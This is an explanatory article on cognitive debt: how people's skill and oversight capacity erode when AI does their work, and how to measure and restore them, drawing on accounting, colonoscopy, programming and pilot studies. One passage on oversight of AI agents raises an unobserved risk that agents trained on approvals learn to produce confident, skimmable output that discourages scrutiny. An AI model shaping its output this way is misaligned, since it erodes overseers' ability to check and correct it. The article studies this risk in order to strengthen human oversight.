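# Remedies for cognitive debt in AI-assisted workplaces

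## What cognitive debt is and what a remedy has to restore

Cognitive debt is the gap between what people can do or understand without AI and what their work, including checking the AI, may demand of them. It grows when AI does the tasks that used to teach people their trade and keep them in practice, while the same people remain responsible for the result. The gap rarely shows while the AI works. The term spread in 2025, but researchers described the problem in process plants and cockpits in the early 1980s.

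*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) documents the case of a Northern European accounting firm it calls AccComp. In 2008 the firm adopted software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and chose a depreciation method. The software then calculated the yearly loss of value and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. It made almost no errors. Seven years later, managers withdrew it to simplify the firm's IT. The general accounting system that replaced it couldn't do this work, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. A company's depreciation for accounting can differ from its depreciation for tax, and the old software had always booked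 the difference. "We kind of didn't even know," one accountant said. AccComp had to call in the software vendor's consultants to trace the missing entries.

The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so this evidence is about older automation. It also rests on what people recalled in interviews, not on tests of their skill. Current AI can also become unavailable. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes user reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all failing on 3 September 2026, so a firm that kept a second supplier as its backup could have lost both. Generative AI also gives wrong answers that look right, a kind of failure that AccComp's accountants hardly ever met.

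### Three uses of the term

The debt metaphor comes from programming. In 1992 Ward Cunningham explained to his boss that shipping first-time code was like borrowing money. It speeds up development, but the extra hours spent working around immature code are interest, which accrues until someone repairs the code. This became known as technical debt. In *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, O'Sullivan (2026) traces the metaphor from there to the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who in 2019 wrote of "intellectual debt": knowledge that works although nobody can explain why, as was the case with aspirin for most of a century.

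A June 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab popularized the term "cognitive debt". They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and used the term for the weaker mental engagement of those who wrote with ChatGPT. In this sense, the debt belongs to an individual and concerns how hard their mind works, regardless of what a job may later require of them.

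Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, applied the term to teams. Storey had taught a course in which students built software products quickly. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. Storey draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who saw a program as a theory in its developers' minds as much as source code. In a follow-up post, Storey defined cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works.

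The economic use of the term comes from Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which treats the debt as the stock of outputs that people produced with AI and could not independently reproduce, verify or correct. People can add to this stock or reduce it. Someone who uses AI only as a tutor and still does the reasoning adds nothing to it.

A situation can fit one of these definitions but not another. A developer who pays little attention while working with AI-written code shows the low engagement that interested Kosmyna's team, but the developer's team has no debt in Storey's sense if a colleague knows that code well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) records another use of the term, for the risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not fully understand, which can arise without any loss of skill. The most useful definitions for judging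 remedies compare the understanding available to a person or team with the understanding that present or future work requires. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. Developers have always used libraries they did not fully understand, and by this definition that is a problem only when the work requires the missing knowledge and nobody on the team has it. The same comparison can be applied to skill and to work outside software.

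### What does not count as cognitive debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) locates technical debt in the code and cognitive debt in people. The two can move in opposite directions, as when AI tidies a program and writes its tests while the developers understand less and less of it. If an AI agent had rewritten the student team's messy code overnight, the technical debt would have shrunk, but the students would have been no better able to explain their design. Storey also names a third kind, intent debt, for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. It matters to any remedy because people cannot easily rebuild an understanding that nobody recorded.

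Some of Storey's readers objected that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent cognitive debt, so the term is just a new name for poor engineering. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to add that even a disciplined team must hold itself back for its understanding to keep up. Storey in effect conceded that the phenomenon is old, but argued that its speed is new.

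Not every lapse of memory is a debt. People who store numbers in a phone have lost something, but nobody relies on them to notice when a number is wrong. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review research on generative AI and human competence. They find no harm in offloading itself, but see a risk when it removes the practice through which people acquire a skill. Whether offloading creates a debt also depends largely on the job. Being unable to find the way without satellite navigation is a debt for an ambulance driver, who has to reach patients when the signal drops, but a commuter has merely offloaded a chore.

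An organization can also give up a skill on purpose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard this as a normal consequence of technology and mention manual gear-shifting; keeping up obsolete skills takes time away from useful ones. AccComp did not make that choice, and the manager who ran the unit was surprised to learn that the know-how had gone. Its accountants still answered for the reports, and *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper on the firm by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), notes that misconduct in tax reporting can, in extreme cases, send an accountant to prison. To give up a skill deliberately, somebody must decide to let it go and arrange for someone else to catch the errors. AccComp bought in that help only after the errors had reached its clients. Some people oppose giving up certain skills even deliberately. Kevin Crowston, an information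 scientist quoted in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, wants society to keep a core of skills that includes the ability to verify a calculation.

### Four losses

AccComp's staff did not all lack the same thing. It helps to keep four losses apart, because each needs a different repair.

Sue, as the researchers call her, had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, but she felt unsure how to do the task once the software was gone. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. (Sociologists also use the word for a management strategy of shifting work to cheaper, less skilled labor.) In an example from medicine, endoscopists' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely, Communications of the ACM reported. The study was observational, and Riva and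 colleagues caution that it does not establish AI as the cause.

Amy and Mary started in the department at about the time the software arrived. They could handle standard depreciation but had never learned the finer points as Sue had, and with the software they had little reason to. Amy recalled tuning out during internal training. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that teaches it. A refresher, meaning practice of a skill already learned, might bring back much of what Sue knew. It would help Amy and Mary far less, because they have little to refresh and need to be taught from the beginning, with real cases and feedback.

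General skill also does not give people an understanding of a particular system or case. Storey's students could program, but a programming course would not have taught them why their own product was built as it was. At AccComp, a skilled accountant from outside would have known that the differences between book and tax depreciation must be recorded, but would still have had to work out, client by client, what the software had been doing for seven years. People gain that understanding by going back over the particular system or files, and what they learn may be of little use for the next one.

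People who still have the skill may also defer to the software. John, the team leader who brought it in, knew fixed-asset accounting well. Yet if the program showed that something should go into a report in a certain way, "we would not start to question that," he said. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Parasuraman and Riley, in their survey of how people use automation, class such overreliance as misuse and link it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. More accounting training would have done little for John at that point, since he had the knowledge and was not applying it. Changing how he made decisions might have helped, for instance with a screen that asked for his own estimate first. The same screen would have done little to fix Amy's gaps, because she had no sound estimate to give on the difficult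 cases.

Deference leaves a person's competence intact, so it is not strictly a debt. It belongs with the others because it also lets errors through and because it leads to the other debts. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop at AccComp in which reliance bred complacency, complacency reduced attention to the task, and inattention eroded the accountants' skills, which made it even harder to work without the software. The firm had safeguards on paper. The program could display the logic behind its figures, the vendor offered training, and one accountant was responsible for keeping the others up to date. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, the firm only encouraged them to attend external courses, and nobody assessed their skills. The accountant in charge of updates left soon after the software's withdrawal.

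A remedy has to restore oversight capacity, which is the ability of the people in charge to detect and correct a specified kind of error, including when the usual automated help is missing or wrong. It differs from unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. John could presumably have drawn up a correct report by hand in 2009 and still have signed a wrong one. The kind of error has to be specified because a reviewer who spots a mistyped purchase price may never notice that a whole step is absent. At AccComp, outsiders reported the missing entries and other outsiders corrected them, so the firm's own oversight capacity for that kind of error was close to zero.

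### Why overseers lose their grip

The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators whatever the designers could not automate. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the plant, so it requires more skill than normal running does. But operators have become less skilled by then, because manual skill deteriorates without use and people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to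 have.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator must also check a computer that was installed because it does the job better, and that makes decisions faster than the operator can check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

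Bainbridge also distinguished long-term knowledge of a process from knowledge of its current state. Operators in manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators can maintain their long-term knowledge through hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator, but neither shows them the plant's current state. Sue's faded skill and the students' lack of understanding of their own product differ in the same way.

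The paper bases its argument on earlier studies of attention and process control and does not measure how much skill people lose to automation. The part that depends on time pressure applies only weakly to offices, because a tax report, unlike a failing reactor, can wait an afternoon for a careful reader. The part about disuse does not depend on time pressure, so it applies to office work as well as to control rooms.

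The time pressure returns with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates Bainbridge's irony for them: "Oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for approval. Users tire and start approving by rule of thumb. Experienced developers, for example, take an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they no longer do the work that kept their judgment sharp. Agents trained on these approvals may also learn to produce confident, skimmable output that discourages scrutiny even more, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise but have not observed.

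The slogan conflates two kinds of decline, tired attention and lost skill, but only attention can recover after a break. Skill declines more from a lack of hands-on work than from overseeing, so an overseer who still did some of the work unaided could keep their skill. The supporting evidence comes from research on older automation, short experiments and users' own reports.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They say that reading an explanation critically requires the capacities that are eroding. The third is that well-aligned AI will make overseers unnecessary. They reply that regulations and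 safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on the approvals of worn-out overseers would not produce such AI. These answers are reasonable, but none shows how fast oversight erodes or by how much, and the choice between remedies depends on that.

Mitchell and colleagues sort countermeasures into six groups, which cover most of the remedies for cognitive debt. Trainings and exercises include regular work without the AI and periodic retraining, to which Bainbridge's paper adds simulators. Workload and scheduling covers breaks, shared shifts and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Role design means giving oversight to people with the relevant expertise, which certification can establish, and not to people who benefit when the AI's output is approved. Strategic friction includes cognitive forcing functions, design features that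 make users think for themselves before or while they see the AI's advice. Decision design limits what an agent may do without approval, which is similar to lowering the level of automation, or how much of a task the machine performs. Behavioral monitoring includes audits of past decisions and seeded errors, known mistakes that someone plants in otherwise verified work to see whether reviewers catch them. Case reconstruction goes further than an audit, because people redo a finished case from its original materials, without the AI's answer, and compare the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. They expect no single mechanism to suffice and recommend combining several, including some, such as rotation and seeded errors, that still work when the overseer's own judgment has declined.

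## How lost competence is measured, and how strong the evidence for it is

Finished work does not show how much of it a person could have done, or checked, without the AI. One junior accountant may work through a depreciation schedule and ask the AI to explain the hard steps, while another may paste in the AI's answer. Both can hand in the same schedule. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, calls the first approach the complement mode, in which the learner keeps making the effort, and the second the substitute mode, in which the AI replaces that effort.

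Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI-assisted practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a bug. Among ordinary users, each standard deviation increase in these signs after ChatGPT's release was associated with slower improvement, by about 6% of the average rating gain. Yao found no clear association among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who took up programming in the AI era and reached the finals of the main university contest, a larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. These are correlations, and strong programmers also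 solve more problems at the first attempt. Still, an employer could not have told from the practice records alone which programmers were learning, and would have needed results from contests without AI.

### Testing with the AI off

The direct way to measure the debt is to switch the AI off and have people check work containing errors the tester already knows about. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out what such a test needs. The cases must be new, or the test may only measure memory of earlier answers. The test must take place some time after people last used the AI, because an effect that appears minutes later may soon pass. It must also include a comparison group that practiced without the AI.

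Without that comparison group, a tester can easily mistake the disruption of removing a tool for a loss of skill. Accountants work more slowly without a spreadsheet, but this doesn't mean that spreadsheets have made them worse at arithmetic. A score lower than the comparison group's doesn't prove that anyone got worse either, since both groups may have improved at different speeds. To establish deskilling, the tester also needs scores from before the AI arrived.

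It is hard to keep participants from using AI when a study requires them to work without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that 35% of the no-AI group used it in pilots for an experiment with programmers, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

A test must also count false alarms. The hit rate, or the share of errors that a reviewer catches, is a poor measure of skill by itself because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. The tester therefore mixes in sound work and records how much of it the reviewer wrongly rejects. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

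d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 95% becomes +1.645. The model assumes that each case raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects every case above a certain threshold. Sound cases scatter around one average level of suspicion and faulty cases around a higher one, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. Reviewers who cannot tell faulty work from sound work have a d′ of 0, however many cases they reject.

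A stricter reviewer has a lower threshold for flagging errors, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged. Someone who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms would catch 79% with 20% false alarms, with no more skill than before. A firm that counted only the errors caught might mistake the lower threshold for successful training.

### Separating the reviewer from the tool

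In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) use the index to work out how much of a team's performance comes from its people. Their numbers come from a simulated organization whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker.

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
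| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

For the first row, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. For the second, z(91.1%) is about 1.348, so d′ is about 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993.

When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add, though the values themselves do not. The squared value is 2.71 for the reviewers alone and 8.96 for the team, so the checker contributes the remaining 6.25. People with no training in the task would score 0.25, which corresponds to catching about 13% of errors. Subtracting 0.25 from 2.71 leaves 2.46 for the staff's expertise. A manager who saw only the 91.1% would not know that the reviewers supply less than a third of the evidence behind it.

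The same arithmetic can reveal automation bias. The tester scores the checker alone on the same cases and adds its squared d′ to that of the unaided reviewers. If the team does worse than the sum predicts, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker. If the team in this example caught only 80% of errors, its d′ would be about 2.5, the same as the checker's own, so the reviewers would be adding nothing. Gan and Gan note that a shortfall may also occur because the reviewers and the checker rely on the same evidence, or because the checker gives only a pass or a fail where a graded score would tell the reviewers more. Scoring the checker alone on new cases from time to time also shows whether it has become worse.

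The subtraction fails if people and the tool make each other more effective. Gan and Gan's test is whether the checker's contribution rises with its user's skill. The simple formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones. If it doesn't, the tester needs a different index.

In this example, switching off the checker lowers detection from 91.1% to 50.0%. This drop measures the effect of removing the tool, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers have lost skill, because they may have caught 50% before the checker was introduced. Only repeated tests can show a decline, and they need to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. A measured value of 1.645 is then compatible with a true value from about 1.16 to 2.13, which corresponds to catching 31% to 69% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Most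 of this uncertainty comes from the clean cases, since a tester who expects only five false alarms could easily see three or eight by chance. Using 400 clean cases cuts the standard error to 0.16.

A test with 100 cases of each kind can distinguish these reviewers from people who would catch 90% of errors. It cannot detect the simulated staff's loss of skill after a single period without practice, which would lower their detection rate from 50% to about 45%. An employer who tests each reviewer once a year on 200 cases will therefore notice only large losses. Detecting smaller ones requires using more cases, waiting longer between tests or pooling the results of many people.

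### Planting errors

Tests like these need faulty work, and in a well-run process real errors may be too rare. The usual solution is to seed errors. Software engineers insert faults into a program to find out whether its tests catch them, and reactor operators have to respond to simulated emergencies. To test people who review research produced by AI, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test or a leak of test data into training data.

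Airport security offers a working example, called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that the threat was artificial or, if they let the bag through, that they missed it. Most screeners will never see a real bomb, so without the artificial images nobody would know whether a given screener could spot one. The images appear unannounced during ordinary shifts, so they test attention as well as skill, unlike a scheduled exam, where people know to look for something.

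An office could plant errors in its AI's output in much the same way, as long as somebody removes any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a client. The office would have to switch off the AI's own checks to measure what people can do alone, because with those checks running, the results would show how well people and the tool work together.

A seeded test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Planting typing mistakes at AccComp, the accounting firm, would not have shown whether its staff could notice missing entries. Planted errors also tend to resemble familiar work. If a checker fails because the work has changed, its users will face unfamiliar cases, so Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the cases they would face if the checker failed.

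Mitchell and colleagues warned that seeded errors are also a way of watching employees. Riva and colleagues recommend measuring unaided competence to monitor the organization, not to screen individuals. This makes statistical sense, because pooled results are more precise than one person's score. But an employer who wants to know who needs retraining has to look at individual scores.

### Colonoscopy with the AI off

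The most discussed evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The endoscopists had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the video image but does not generate text. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with 648 done without AI afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing only for chance in samples of this size, the true drop could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points.

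The study measured unaided performance on real patients, which few other studies do. But nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so it is impossible to calculate d′ from the results. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well the doctor searches for them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the objections that other researchers have published to the colonoscopy study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, and doctors find less when they hurry. It covered only 19 endoscopists. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

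The difference between the patients is the most serious of these problems because it could cause a drop without any loss of skill. The other two measures are weaker evidence against deskilling, since a fall that is not statistically significant may still be real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the finding a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis but comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

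A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

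The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of procedures before the AI was introduced, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after it was removed. The final rate was higher than the first mostly because doctors who found many polyps did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase. That difference nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for who did each procedure, so the AI apparently taught these doctors little, although it helped them while they used it.

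The trial is only partly reassuring. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to what Budzyń's team reported. On average, the experienced doctors did about 180 procedures with the AI and the less experienced doctors about 90, which may be too few to erode a habit. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer after the AI was removed. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the trial had no group that never used AI, so other changes over the three and a half years could have hidden a loss. The measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI helped mostly with finding small adenomas, so a loss of vigilance might show first in the small polyps.

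### Experiments with generative AI

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but most of them last about an hour or less. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

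The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding bugs, the skill closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the typical participant without AI ran into three errors while programming and had to work out how to fix them, whereas the typical AI user ran into only one.

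Scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their bugs took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more motivated or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

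This is evidence of never-skilling, because participants had no skill with the library to lose. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment does not show what either group would have remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which leave people less to do than a chat assistant, to reduce learning even more, but they did not test this.

People can also fail at oversight because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with three randomized experiments. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked on fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the other group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in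 the other group, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected their data. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying answers. Only six people dropped out of the AI group, compared with 43 from the other, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. To address this, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 667 people, selected with a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

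The third experiment, with 201 people and questions on reading comprehension, again found both effects. Former AI users answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%. The others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The loss of unaided performance appeared in all three experiments, while the evidence on persistence is less consistent. In the second experiment, the effect was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had the AI, but again the participants had chosen for themselves how to use it.

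Liu and colleagues tested people right after taking the AI away, when some may have been annoyed or still adjusting. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The participants also received a flat payment and had little reason to persist, unlike a reviewer who has to sign for the result.

The essay study that popularized the term "cognitive debt" is weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Measured connections between brain regions were weaker in people who had more outside help. In the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools switched to ChatGPT. This switch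 is the closest the study comes to testing for cognitive debt. Kosmyna's team reported that the former ChatGPT users' brain activity and recall did not fully return to normal.

Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the fourth session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They add that the session reused familiar essay topics and had no comparison group that kept its original tool, so practice with the topics could explain some of the results. They also found that the preprint contradicts itself on which of the two groups quoted more accurately in that session. The brain findings came from up to 1,000 statistical tests, and it is unclear how the preprint corrected for chance findings.

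The study did not test whether the ChatGPT users had become worse at writing essays or at finding mistakes in them, so even a flawless version could not have answered that question. People remember less of a text they did not write, and Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker connections between brain regions may reflect a change of strategy or less motivation.

### Skills that people kept

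Some people learn from working with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents using it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Yao notes that during outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that agents may have learned by seeing how customers reacted to each reply, but cautions that evidence from outages at one firm is no substitute for a randomized long-term test. The outages also tested how fast people worked, and an agent can pick up good phrases from an AI without getting better at noticing when it gives a customer wrong information.

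Riva and colleagues describe two experiments with unaided tests after a delay. In one, access to generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on a new topic by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. In the other, 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms worked with or without an AI drafting assistant for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, even though the AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Yao reports that juniors who had used the AI were more likely than other juniors to do either well or badly on the final task, a difference that a firm would miss if it looked only at the average. The researchers concluded that the AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

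Trattner mentions another experiment, on a decision-making task, in which AI helped people while it was available and left no detectable loss or gain afterwards. By contrast, the longest study Trattner cites, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, estimates that those who took up AI got better marks for homework and worse ones in closed-book exams. The students were not assigned to AI at random, so these estimates depend on assumptions about how AI users would have done without it. A field experiment in high-school mathematics also found better practice work and worse exam results among students with an unrestricted chatbot.

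The evidence is therefore stronger for never-skilling than for deskilling. Randomized experiments show that people who let AI do an unfamiliar task learn less from it, at least in the short run. The evidence on losing an established skill consists of one disputed study and one trial that found no loss, both in colonoscopy with AI that only recognizes images. None of these studies tested whether people who had lost a skill regained it once the AI was gone. The Norwegian trial came closest, but its doctors showed no loss to recover from.

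### A trial that could test a remedy

Gan and Gan propose a workplace trial that could settle some of these questions. Teams that do the same recurring checks would all receive an AI checking tool, but in random order, with perhaps three of twelve teams starting each quarter. Before the first team starts, the researchers would test how well everyone detects errors unaided. They would repeat the test at intervals, with the tool switched off, on new cases with known errors. Until the last teams started, the researchers could compare teams with and without the tool, and so separate its effect from other changes at the firm. Teams that work closely together would have to start at the same time, because colleagues pass on habits.

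This staggered rollout tests only whether the tool causes a loss. To test a remedy, such as regular practice or training, the researchers would use a separate lottery to choose which teams with the tool receive it. If unaided detection fell in the teams without the remedy and held steady in the teams with it, the remedy would have worked. If detection held steady in both groups, the remedy would be unnecessary. The researchers would have to test what people learned as well as record their hours, because teams can learn different amounts in the same training time.

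Repeated tests would also show how fast skill fades. In Gan and Gan's model, a person's score above the untrained baseline is what remains from the previous test plus what practice and training have added since. Chance errors in the scores make skill seem to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, the researchers can score two halves of each test separately and use one half to adjust for the errors in the other. An organization needs the rate of fading to calculate how much skill it must hold in reserve.

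The trial would need many teams or many rounds of testing, because a single test with 200 cases cannot detect the loss that the model predicts for one period. The comparison between teams with and without the tool ends when the last team receives it, which may be too soon for a skill that takes years to fade. The comparison between teams with and without training can continue for as long as the firm keeps the two groups separate.

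## Regular work without the AI

If people lose a skill because they stop using it, an obvious remedy is the unassisted exercise, in which they do real or realistic work with the AI switched off. The exercise is meant to maintain their competence, whereas a test only measures it, but one session can do both if somebody scores the work.

Employers can organize such exercises in several ways. On AI-free days or shifts, a whole team works without the AI on whatever comes in. Under a quota, each person must handle a certain share of cases unaided, perhaps one in ten. An entry threshold requires newcomers to complete a number of cases unaided before they get access to the AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions AI-free settings and entry thresholds among the arrangements that institutions use, but reports no results from either.

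At AccComp, the accounting firm that withdrew its depreciation software, a quota of schedules done by hand might have kept Sue, the experienced accountant, from losing her skill. Amy and Mary had never learned the difficult parts, so they would first have needed an entry threshold, with cases that included those parts and a colleague to correct their mistakes. They would also have needed a quota afterwards, because passing a threshold does not stop a skill from fading.

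To learn what the software had been booking for a particular client, the accountants would have had to work unaided on that client's current files. Exercises on invented companies would not have taught them this. Unaided work helps least with deference, because it gives people no AI output to question. John, the team leader who did not question the program's reports, would not have practised questioning them on days without it.

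### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Much of the evidence on unaided practice comes from airline pilots, who spend most of a flight supervising older automation that follows fixed rules. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations.

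Modern pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether this has the same effect on their flying skills as not flying. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours of experience, completed about five hours of tests in a simulator. They flew with different combinations of automation. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director only shows the pilot which movements to make, and the flight management computer tracks the route and determines what comes next.

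The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases with the autopilot and flight director off, compared with 2% when everything was on. That difference was not statistically significant.

Casner's team then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned early in their training. Only one of the 16 completed the route without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. All but one could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. They made the serious errors when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

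The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on it, but the five who did not look at the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When blocked sensors made every airspeed display wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Oversight capacity includes correcting errors as well as detecting them, and these pilots were much better at detecting errors than correcting them.

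The pilots' practice habits may explain this. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on "to keep my skills sharp." Only two sometimes turned off both, and none practiced navigating by beacon. Most of their manual flying therefore exercised their hands while computers still planned the route and watched for faults, and hand-flying alone does not maintain skill in planning and diagnosis.

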